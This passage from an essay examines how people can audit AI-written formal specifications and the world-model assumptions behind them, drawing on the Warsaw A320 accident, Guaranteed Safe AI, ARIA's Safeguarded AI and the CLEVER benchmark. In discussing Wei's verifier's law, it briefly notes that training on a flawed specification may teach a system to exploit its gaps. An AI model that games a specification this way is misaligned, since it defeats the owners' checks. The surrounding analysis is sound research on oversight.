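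The service can also generate test questions from the uploaded document, which saves the owner work, but these questions are unlikely to cover a group of customers that the document omits.

### Specifications that state the obvious

Even a perfect translation is of little use if the request was trivial. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, argued in March 2026 that this is the usual result when beginners have AI write their specifications. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Wayne examines a project with an AI-written specification in Alloy, a language for modeling systems. It defines when a computer may import a snapshot of data:

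*canImport* = the policy allows unsigned imports, or the snapshot is signed

It then asks the Alloy software to check two properties:

- If the policy forbids unsigned imports and the snapshot is unsigned, the computer can't import it.
- If the snapshot is signed, the computer can import it.

Both follow directly from the definition, so at most they check that somebody wrote the definition correctly. The file also lacked a line it needed to run, so apparently nobody had run the checks.

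Wayne sees this problem in almost every AI-written specification. In Wayne's experience, models write properties that catch a programmer forgetting to update a variable. They rarely write ones that catch two processes interfering with each other or a bad outcome that comes several steps after its cause, and those are the failures that make formal methods worthwhile. Wayne and a client also asked Claude explicitly for a good *liveness* property (one requiring that something eventually happens), and it couldn't produce one.

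Back-translation wouldn't expose this weakness. If the requirement is to deny unsigned imports when the policy forbids them, the first property matches it, and a judge would probably confirm the match. One mode of claimcheck also looks for vacuous statements, but it wouldn't supply the subtler property that nobody had requested.

Wayne qualifies the criticism by noting that Cheng Huang, a specification expert, got a model to write a much more demanding property, that a read never returns data older than the latest committed version. Experts may therefore get better results than beginners, which is bad news for anyone hoping AI will remove the need for expertise. Wayne also wrote that the article might be "laughably obsolete by June".

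Lahiri's article from the same month comes closest to a reply, though it doesn't mention Wayne. Lahiri cites an experiment in which specifications written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. So models can write properties that aren't obvious. But each of these specifications was a condition on the result of a single function, and Wayne's main complaint is about concurrent systems.

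### When every check shares the same misreading

Suppose an owner asks a model for a program that deletes files older than 30 days. The owner means files that nobody has changed for 30 days, but the model takes "older" to mean created more than 30 days ago. It writes the program and the specification that way and proves that they match. A blind back-translation might read, "The program deletes every file created more than 30 days ago." A judge model that interprets "older" the same way will confirm that this matches the request. The owner would probably notice the word "created", which is a good reason for the owner to read the back-translation even when a model has approved it.

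*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) replaces the judge with a solver. A model translates a rule into logic, then into English, then into logic again, and the solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Before any repairs, they were equivalent for 45 to 67 percent of rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes. One of the researchers checked a small sample by hand and found that 13 of the 14 formulas that passed were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that failed. Some correct formulas failed because the model turned an exception into a positive duty when translating them into English.

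The solver compares the two formulas with each other, not with the original rule. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will probably lack it too, and so will the second formula. The two formulas then agree, and the rule passes the check.

A second model, like a second human reader, helps little if it misses the same faults as the first. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so adding a second judge rarely changed the outcome. Most of those translations may have been faithful, but the models' agreement is weak evidence of that.

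Asking the judges about both a claim and its negation exposes some shared errors, because a model that accepts both has contradicted itself. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested this on pairs of models that agreed on a wrong answer. Depending on the pair and the task, such contradictions accounted for 30 to 78 percent of the false agreements in the models' written answers. In the rest, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so checking for contradictions cannot detect the error.

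Changing the notation can help even with a single model. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3.6-Flash write 30 specifications for the task of finding the last position at which a list's value drops below the one before it, or returning −1 if there is none. Only five were correct, while eight made the same mistake of accepting −1 for every list, so a majority vote would choose a wrong specification. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], those eight would accept −1 as well as the right answer, 1 (counting from 0).

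Dai and colleagues instead build two small formal languages for each task from pieces of the model's first attempts. They cut the pieces differently for each language, so the model can't translate a formula from one to the other just by swapping symbols. The model writes the specification in both languages, and the method accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was higher than with the best alternative they tried, by a relative 12 percent on one benchmark and 43 percent on a harder one. The tests used fairly small models and short programming exercises.

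Using different models also helped Amrollahi and colleagues, though less than the improvement in their results suggests. When two formulas disagreed, a model chose which translation step to repair. For traffic rules, GPT-5.2 chose the first step 83 percent of the time. When Claude Opus 4.6 made the choice instead, the number of traffic rules whose formulas agreed in the end rose from 124 to 136 out of 150. But the original instructions were to examine the steps in order, and rewording them was enough to stop GPT-5.2 from nearly always choosing the first one.

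When a model writes a specification, what it has already seen may matter as much as which model is used. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models, including GPT-5.5, a requirement and a program that violated it. Each model wrote a correct specification, which would have exposed the bug, only about a quarter of the time. Some failures were syntax errors, and in others the faulty code misled the model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that a second agent can inherit a misunderstanding from the first agent's code, explanation or tests. It leaves open whether hiding these from the second agent is enough, or whether that agent must also be a different model.

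## Checking the assumptions that connect a specification to the world

An owner can understand and agree with every clause of a specification and still get a system that fails. A lift's owner wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the control software can only switch a motor and read sensors. A specification for the software therefore has to rely on assumptions about the lift.

### The scheme of Zave and Jackson

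In the 1990s two computer scientists, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, worked out how these assumptions fit together with the specification. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three descriptions:

- *R*, the requirement: what the owner wants to be true in the world.
- *E*, the domain assumptions: what is true of the world whatever the machine does.
- *S*, the specification: what the machine must do, in terms of things it can sense or control.

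The requirement has to follow logically from the other two, with no further knowledge of the world:

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

In Jackson's lift, the sensor at each floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. These two facts belong to *E*. *S* requires the software to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, so if the owner wants it to stop within half an inch of the floor, *R* follows from *E* and *S*.

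Suppose a worn brake lets the car rise 10 inches instead of 8. The car stops 1.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip. The software still does what *S* requires, and the derivation is still valid, but one of its premises is false. Nobody could find this out by reading *S*, which doesn't mention the brake.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft had ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forward. Both are dangerous in flight, so the software blocked them until the aircraft was on the ground. It had no sensor for "on the ground" and relied on these conditions, according to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report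 on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994):

| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both turn faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed |

Suppose the requirement is that the spoilers work whenever the aircraft is on the ground and never in the air. It follows from the condition in the table only with two assumptions:

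1. If the condition holds, the aircraft is on the ground.
2. If the aircraft is on the ground, the condition holds.

In Warsaw the second assumption was false. The crew had heard warnings of windshear (a sudden change of wind), so they flew about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear registered contact 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway, and the left one 9 seconds later, at 1,525 meters. In between, neither the spoilers nor the reversers would work, and the crew had no way to override the software.

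The extra speed mattered because it kept the wings producing lift. Each shock absorber needed a load of 6,300 kg to compress, and the aircraft weighed about 58,900 kg. Even if the two main gears shared the load equally, both would compress only once the wings carried less than about 79 percent of the weight. The tyres were probably sliding on water from early in the landing run, so the wheel-speed alternative didn't help either.

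An auditor could have read the condition for the spoilers correctly and approved it. It contains no ambiguous word and, unlike the proofs about Wi-Fi, is not missing a property. It looks like a cautious definition of being on the ground. Loosening the condition to require a smaller load on the shock absorbers would make the second assumption fail less often, but it would make the first riskier, because an aircraft that merely brushed the runway could lose its lift.

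The report blames the accident mainly on the crew's decisions and lists the design as something that affected their actions. The software delay may still have been decisive. At the average deceleration in the report, the aircraft could have slowed from 170 to 154 knots in about 330 meters, instead of the 755 it covered between the two contacts. That would have shortened the stopping distance by more than 400 meters, and the report estimates that the aircraft needed only another 310 to stop. This is only a rough indication, because brakes work poorly on wheels that carry little weight.

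The report also contradicts itself about whether the 72-knot condition applied to the wheel brakes. According to one passage it didn't, but according to others it did. Ladkin (1995) used a formal notation to complete the crew manual's description of the braking system. Doing so is a good way to remove that kind of confusion, but it can't make the second assumption true.

### Smith's argument about models

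*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) had already explained why no proof could detect such an error. The essay opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signal. The officials who assessed the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

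Designers begin with a model, a description of the world that leaves most things out. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model, so a proof shows only that the two agree. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. If the model includes missiles and aircraft but not the moon, a program that reports the moon as missiles can satisfy its specification. Testing the program in a simulation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the designers would build the simulation from the same model.

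Adding the missing facts one by one doesn't solve this in general. Smith imagines a specification that requires a refrigerator to keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees. It seems clear until a customer puts a plugged-in toaster inside or runs the refrigerator upside down. The manufacturer would reply that this isn't proper use, but nobody can list every improper use in advance.

Smith's argument is strong against calling a proof a guarantee about the world, but weaker against auditing specifications, because it applies to every kind of reasoning, and Smith extends it to people too. A programmer who read the warning system's code in 1959 would probably have had the same model in mind, one that left out the moon.

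Some models are more reliable than others. Smith thinks modeling works best in "systematic domains", such as warehouse inventories, where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance, and worst where much depends on human intentions. According to Jackson, the inside of a computer is an especially favorable case because engineers built the hardware to behave as its manual describes. A programmer can therefore usually trust the manual, but has no such assurance about a description of a wet runway.

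### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that people should rely on explicit models of the world when they decide whether to trust a powerful AI system. Their framework has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
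- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the safety specification according to the world model. The proof may instead put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

In Jackson's terms, the world model is *E* and the safety specification is *R*. The verifier checks the AI system itself, so people audit *E* and *R* instead of judging each of the system's outputs.

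This makes *R* easier to judge, because it can describe things its owners care about. For the A320, it might require the spoilers to deploy within a second of touchdown and never in the air. A pilot can assess that without knowing anything about shock absorbers. But the world model then has to describe lift, tyres, rain and whatever else affects the landing, which moves much of the difficulty from the specification to the model.

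Dalrymple and colleagues' case that people can audit a world model rests mainly on how the model is written. A neural network's knowledge of the world is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read. A world model can instead be a program or a set of causal relationships with stated probabilities, which experts can examine. Their framework ranks a system with no explicit world model lowest and a trained black-box simulator only slightly higher. A causal model that human experts have fully audited ranks much higher, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of basic physical laws ranks above that.

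The model doesn't have to be exact. It can include a range for anything uncertain, and the proof then has to hold for the whole range. Suppose the model assumes only that an aircraft on a wet runway slows by at least 0.13 g, the lowest rate the Warsaw report gives for the end of the runway. An aircraft that touches down at 154 knots may then need almost 2,500 meters to stop. At 0.213 g, the average in Warsaw, it would need about 1,500 meters. The cautious model is more likely to be true and easier to defend to an auditor, but a controller based on it would refuse many safe landings.

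### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that this approach can protect people from the most serious AI threats any time soon. Like Smith, Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and the physical world is not made of symbols. Dickson also argues that biology and human society are too complex to model accurately enough, that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail even with a perfect model, and that AI is unlikely to remove these obstacles before the threats arrive. Dickson adds that anyone who receives a proof about a physical system has to keep inspecting the system to make sure the proof still applies.

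Complexity is a serious problem, for example, for an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Proving that the system never approves a sequence that could harm people would require a model of what any possible sequence can do in a human body. No such model exists, and using a range of possible effects wouldn't help, because the range would have to be so wide that the system could approve almost nothing.

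Supporters can reply that the system should prove something narrower, for example that it rejects every sequence that closely resembles one on a list of known pathogens. That proof needs almost no biology in the world model, and people could audit both the list and the definition of "closely resembles". But the reply makes the proof possible by weakening *R* so that it doesn't cover new pathogens, which may be the main reason for worrying about AI in this area.

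A better reply is available for machines that people design. Engineers can make a simple model true by adding sensors, strengthening a brake or keeping people out of a robot's workspace. They have always relied on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, with safety margins, and mostly with good results. Dickson's point about inspection still applies, since a lift's brake wears out however carefully engineers modeled it. But lift owners already pay for inspections, and an explicit assumption about the brake gives the inspector a specific value to check.

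Dickson's case is therefore strongest for open-ended systems that act among people, and much weaker for a machine in surroundings that engineers control.

### What ARIA's programme has changed

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. Its aim was to show that AI could control systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

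In late 2025 the programme cancelled its plan to fund a team that would develop specialized AI for the work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the abilities anyway. ARIA moved the plan's £18 million to tools for modeling and proof. In 2026 it also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

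In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann attributes the changes partly to faster AI progress and also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. Neither reason is a concession to Dickson. Still, the programme has moved from energy grids and supply chains toward software and hardware, where the assumptions are usually easier to state and engineers can do more to make them true.

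Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the proofs. He wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, but these tools are still aims of a programme that runs until the end of 2027. The most concrete result in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, as of December 2026, comes from a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA gives no figures on how often auditors notice a false assumption in such a model, so the claim that people can audit world models is still largely untested.

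### What an auditor can do with a world model

An auditor can begin by trying to break each assumption. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, argue that first drafts of assumptions tend to be too ideal, and describe a systematic way to look for exceptions. The auditor negates the assumption and asks what could make the negation true. For the second assumption about the spoilers, the negation has three parts:

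- the aircraft is on the ground;
- at least one main shock absorber is not compressed;
- the wheels on at least one main landing gear are turning at 72 knots or less.

Someone who knows aircraft can now look for situations that fit. Landing on one gear and landing fast on a flooded runway are obvious candidates. The method still relies on the expert's knowledge of aviation, but it gives them a more precise question than whether the condition looks right.

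The auditor can also compare the model's predictions with measurements. A model of landings might predict how long the second shock absorber takes to compress after the first, and flight recorders contain the actual times. The measurements have to come from real landings, not from a simulator. Rare conditions are still hard to check this way. The aircraft in Warsaw had made 6,721 flights, and few of them can have combined a tailwind, a crosswind, heavy rain and extra speed.

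If nobody can test the model in some conditions, the auditor can insist that the system isn't used in them. The A320's manual, for example, allowed a tailwind of at most 10 knots and gave no landing distances for stronger ones. In Warsaw the tailwind was 18 knots at touchdown. The manual also let pilots add up to 20 knots to their approach speed in windshear without explaining how to calculate the longer landing distance, so a crew could follow the manual and still end up outside the range its tables covered.

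A limit is useful only if somebody notices when the system crosses it. The crew's instruments displayed the wind, and the difference between airspeed and ground speed also showed the tailwind, but the crew didn't react. Ammann's plan includes software that compares observations with the world model and reports any mismatch. In one version, a backup controller can take over from the main one.

The backup needs a safe action and enough time to carry it out. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, the crew could still have abandoned the landing and flown another approach. At 170 knots, each second of hesitation used up 87 meters of runway. The backup also depends on assumptions, such as that the engines will respond, and an auditor has to check those too.

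### The same assumptions behind the output

An auditor who read the A320's braking code instead of the specification would have found much the same condition, based on two shock absorbers or two wheel speeds. The assumption that an aircraft on the ground always satisfies this condition would have been just as false, and even harder to see. Someone who reviews an AI system's plan for a power grid also relies on hidden assumptions, because they have to predict what the plan will do using a mental model of the grid that nobody else can inspect.

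In the comparison of two audits, false assumptions about the world appeared as an extra source of failures on the formal route. They cause the same failures on the direct route, but those are already counted in the share of faulty outputs that readers miss. Smith's argument therefore doesn't favor either route.

Direct auditing has an advantage when people can try the output in the real world. A test flight exposes the software to real rain and real tyres, and to effects that nobody thought to write down. Smith considers a proof at best an addition to this kind of experience. But some systems can't be tried this way, such as Smith's example of a missile defense system, which nobody could test in a real war.

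Writing the assumptions down lets more people check them, but it also gives them more to read. The sorting routine needs little extra text, because its only assumptions are about the computer and the list. For an autopilot, the world model could easily be longer than the control software. But many systems can share a world model, just as many proofs share the definitions in Mathlib. A model of how aircraft behave on wet runways could serve every new version of the braking software, whereas people who review each version directly have to reconsider the runway every time.

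## Whether a right specification is easier to recognize than to write

An AI model can draft a specification, and the world model behind it, in minutes. An owner who could never write the specification might still recognize the right one. Researchers use the term *generation–verification gap* for the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognizing one. How far owners can rely on AI-written specifications depends largely on whether this gap exists for specifications.

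Factoring is a very clear case of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a blog post, points out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second.

Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. A problem belongs to NP if every correct "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a *certificate*, that one fixed procedure *V* can check quickly:

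the answer for *x* is yes ↔ there is a short *c* such that *V*(*x*, *c*) accepts

For factoring, *x* is the large number, *c* is the pair of factors, and *V* multiplies the factors and checks that the product is *x*. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

### A specification has no certificate

As a formula, the faithfulness of a specification *S* means that for every possible output *o*:

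*S* accepts *o* ↔ the owner would accept *o*

A computer can often work out the left side, but the right side depends on a person's intention, which no fixed procedure contains. The condition also covers every output, whereas a "yes" answer to an NP problem needs only one certificate. A writer therefore cannot supply a proof that a specification is faithful.

If a specification is unfaithful, any output on which it and its owner disagree is something like a certificate of the error. The one-clause sorting specification, which requires only that the output be in order, accepts the empty list for any input. Such an output may be hard to find, but the owner can usually confirm the disagreement at a glance.

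When an owner and a formula agree on a set of outputs, this proves the formula faithful only if the outputs cover every case. For a rule with 20 yes-or-no conditions, checking every combination would take the owner about 2,900 hours at ten seconds each. The owner can cover all the cases at once only by reading the formula, which they may misread.

### Wei's "verifier's law"

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are easier to verify than to solve, and that this asymmetry predicts what AI will learn to do. According to his "law", AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei acknowledges that checking isn't always easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and testing a new diet takes years even though proposing one takes a moment.

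Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train AI on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

With a formal specification, a proof checker can usually meet the conditions about speed and volume, but its result tracks quality only if the specification is faithful. Wei's law is therefore a good reason to expect AI to become very good at satisfying specifications, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a specification is right. Gaps also become more dangerous, because training on a specification with a gap may teach a system to exploit it.

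Wei points out that people can make solutions easier to check by preparing in advance. With an answer key, anyone can check a solution to a competition problem immediately, and with a thorough set of tests they can check a short program without reading it. A specification is the same kind of preparation. Like an answer key, it also has to be checked, and Wei doesn't discuss that step.

Laypeople can see that photos appear on a website like Instagram, but they can't easily tell whether strangers can get at the private ones. Wei's example, that any layperson can quickly verify that such a site works, is therefore too optimistic.

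### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejected the general claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one in a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth argues that people's intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check, so it supports only a much weaker claim. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

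Several readers replied that this comparison is unfair, because the writer may choose an easy case while the checker has to deal with the hardest. One gave the example of a pile of sand that must be more than six inches high. Someone who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches doesn't need a better ruler, because they can ask for a taller pile. A customer can likewise send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Another reply was that the checker can demand a proof along with the program, and checking a proof is easy. The same answer works for another example in the discussion, a number that is the product of exactly two primes, which is easy to make but hard to recognize unless its maker supplies the primes.

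These replies are right about programs and explain why formal verification is useful at all. They work less well for specifications. It is good practice for an owner to send back a formula that is too long or obscure, but this doesn't remove wrong formulas that look simple.

Others in the discussion defended Wentworth by arguing that checking becomes hard when a claim has to hold for all inputs, especially when somebody may be hiding something. They thought writing secure software was easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure. An opponent answered that once anyone points out a security hole, others can easily confirm it. That is also true, but another commenter noted that finding and fixing problems one by one never shows that none are left.

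Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expects people to be able to delegate much of AI safety work to AI systems. Wentworth attributes most of their disagreement to different views on how easy it is to verify a solution. Wentworth says most of the goods in an ordinary house are worse than they need to be in ways that buyers never notice.

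A commenter on the post applies this to formal proofs. If an AI system proved that a particular fridge best served the commenter's long-term values, the commenter couldn't check whether the proof's assumptions about those values were right, because "I don't understand my own values well enough." The commenter also claims that stating what you want in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

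Another commenter replied that choosing a fridge isn't a hard computation. If someone could write a function to score fridges, a program could quickly score every fridge on the market and pick the best. This seems right, but then the whole difficulty is in writing the scoring function, which is a specification.

The claim about the amount of work is too strong. It may hold for a payroll program, but the square root of a whole number can be specified in one line, however elaborate the program that computes it. Wentworth's examples mostly show that recognizing a good answer can be hard, but it could still be easier than writing one. To find out, researchers have to give both tasks to the same people.

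### People who read and write temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, did this for linear temporal logic (LTL). Two of them had heard a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to the logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although the audience knew some LTL. They wondered how common such mistakes were, even among trained people.

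After a first round with 90 students to develop the questions, they tested three more groups. Participants put short formulas into English and turned English sentences into formulas. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, and the last group had a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
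|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who thought aloud | 24% | 47% |

In every group, people made about twice as many mistakes when writing formulas as when reading them. This is the most direct evidence that specifications are harder to write than to read. However, the percentages count answers, not people, and the reading and writing questions didn't match exactly. Some of the students' wrong formulas were also reasonable interpretations of an ambiguous sentence. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on.

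The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Some participants added an operator instead, as in this formula about a red light:

G *Red* U ¬*Red*

Greenman and colleagues, who specialize in misreadings of temporal logic, overlook a case when they call this formula unsatisfiable. It is unsatisfiable only if the light is on at the start. If the light is off, ¬*Red* is true immediately and the formula holds.

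Putting a formula into English is also easier than auditing it. Someone can turn *Red* U *Green* into "red is on until green is on" without knowing that the formula requires green to come on eventually. Half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, missed this requirement at least once in the reading task. An auditor who understands a formula must then notice any difference between it and what the owner wants, and readers tend to approve what they are shown, as Siu and colleagues found in the flag game.

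The figures don't show how well people check their own formulas. A student's mistakes in writing and reading formulas are probably related. A student who believes that U doesn't require the second event will write the formula on that belief and then read it back the same way. If the mistakes were independent, a student who writes 47 percent of formulas wrongly and misreads 23 percent would both miswrite and misread about 11 percent, so the actual share is probably higher.

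### Models that write and judge

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Jan Leike makes the same argument for code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a model points to a possible bug, a person can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. A criticism of a specification helps in the same way as an unwanted output, because it gives the owner something specific to confirm. It doesn't help with faults the model overlooks.

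Two benchmarks test how well models write specifications. In *CLEVER* (2025), a model must write a Lean specification from an English description of a short function, then prove it equivalent to a reference specification that it didn't see while writing. Early systems succeeded on at most 3 of the 161 problems. *VERINA* (2025) objects that this method assumes a sound and complete reference, which real projects don't have. *VERINA* also has references, but it mostly uses tests to compare a model's specification with them.

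The audit of CLEVER by Sosso and colleagues comes closest to measuring the same model as writer and judge. Each model wrote specifications, and a fresh copy of it tried to prove them equivalent to the references. If no proof was possible, the copy had to decide whether the specification was wrong, the reference was wrong, or both were defensible readings of the English. For the 80 problems whose references turned out to be sound, the results over all runs were:

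| Model | Proved equivalent to the reference | Equivalent, or defensible in the model's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44 | 63 |

The proofs settle the first column, but the difference between the columns is less certain. The CLEVER team agreed that 13 of the English descriptions allow more than one reading. But Claude judged its own formulas defensible, and Sosso and colleagues checked its arguments only for obvious mistakes. Claude found faults in its own work ten times in the first run and twice after receiving better instructions. Nobody knows how many it missed, and AI judges have missed many faults in other tests.

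The models did better than the people who wrote the references. Of the 80 flawed references, 48 had errors in how the writer had used Lean, and 15 problems had the same error, an "and" where the writer needed "if". For example, a function might need to return the largest number in any list that isn't empty. The writer needs "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest number" (*P* → *Q*). The flawed version is "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest number" (*P* ∧ *Q*). Both sound plausible in English, but no program can satisfy the flawed version when the list is empty.

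In its first run, Claude reported errors in 67 references after comparing them with specifications it had written itself. When it instead tried to write programs and prove that they met the references, it reported errors in only 44, and it proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references. The better way to recognize an error was therefore to write a second specification from the same request and compare the two. An auditor who did this by hand would save no work, because they would have to write a specification anyway. But a model can write the second specification, so the auditor only has to judge the cases where the two disagree.

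Such a comparison has its own trap. CLEVER counts specifications *P* and *Q* as equivalent if, for every program *f*:

(*P* holds for *f* on every input) ↔ (*Q* holds for *f* on every input)

If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides are always false and the proof is trivial. Claude produced two proofs of this kind.

Another way to use the gap is to give the owner a list of readings to choose from. Sosso and colleagues took 24 problems with sound references that Claude had failed to match after the better instructions, and asked Claude for every admissible reading, up to four per problem. The list included the reference's reading for 9 of the problems. For the other 15, an owner who wanted that reading could at best have noticed that none of the options was right.

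### What an audit leaves behind

A writer's error rate and an auditor's miss rate together determine how far an owner can trust an accepted specification. Let *p* be the share of specifications that are unfaithful, *m* the share of those that the auditor accepts, and *a* the share of faithful ones that the auditor accepts. The share of accepted specifications that are wrong is:

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

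For *p*, take the 14 percent of statements found unfaithful in the sample from Formal Conjectures. No study gives *m* and *a* for such statements, so both are assumptions here. If the auditor misses half of the unfaithful statements and accepts every faithful one (*m* = 0.5, *a* = 1), then 7 statements in 100 are wrong and accepted, and 86 are right and accepted. About 7.5 percent of the accepted ones are wrong. Other assumptions give different results:

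| *m* | *a* | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6% |

If an auditor also rejects a fifth of the faithful statements, the accepted ones are less reliable, because a smaller share of them is faithful. An audit multiplies the odds that an accepted specification is wrong by *m*/*a*, where *m* is the share of wrong specifications the auditor accepts and *a* is the share of faithful ones. If *m* equals *a*, the audit is no better than discarding specifications at random.

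The 7.5 percent figure is too pessimistic for someone who relies on a proof, because only 3 percent of the sampled statements were too weak. With *p* = 0.03 and the same assumptions about the auditor, 1.5 percent of the accepted statements would be too weak.

### One specification for many outputs

The time needed to audit a specification matters less if the owner can reuse it. Suppose the audit takes 40 hours and directly reviewing one version of the program takes 8. For a single version, direct review is much faster. After five versions the two methods have taken equal time, and after 50 direct review has taken 400 hours, compared with 40 for the audit. This assumes that the specification stays the same and that a machine proves each new version correct.

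The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark has formal statements of 68 conjectures, which let Adamczewski and Bloom grade 340 attempts by five AI models without a referee. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent, and the other four models scored 0. First Proof, by contrast, needs referees to grade every new system.

A specification can also be reused within one program. Lahiri reports that one well-chosen class invariant, a condition that every operation on a data structure must preserve, can replace hundreds of specifications of separate functions. This greatly helps an owner who will read one formula but not several hundred.

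Reusing a specification repeats any error in it. Suppose 7.5 percent of accepted specifications are wrong and every wrong one leads to a faulty program. If 50 programs each have their own specification, the owner can expect three or four faulty programs and has a 98 percent chance of at least one. If all 50 share one specification, the expected number is the same, but there is a 92.5 percent chance that none are faulty and a 7.5 percent chance that all are. An owner who could survive a few failures but not 50 at once might prefer separate specifications.

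A shared error is easier to repair because one correction covers every program, although somebody then has to prove them all again. More users also have a chance to notice it. CLEVER's flawed references were in use for about a year before Sosso and colleagues reported them. The next release is due to correct them, but any earlier score that depended on a flawed reference is still in print.
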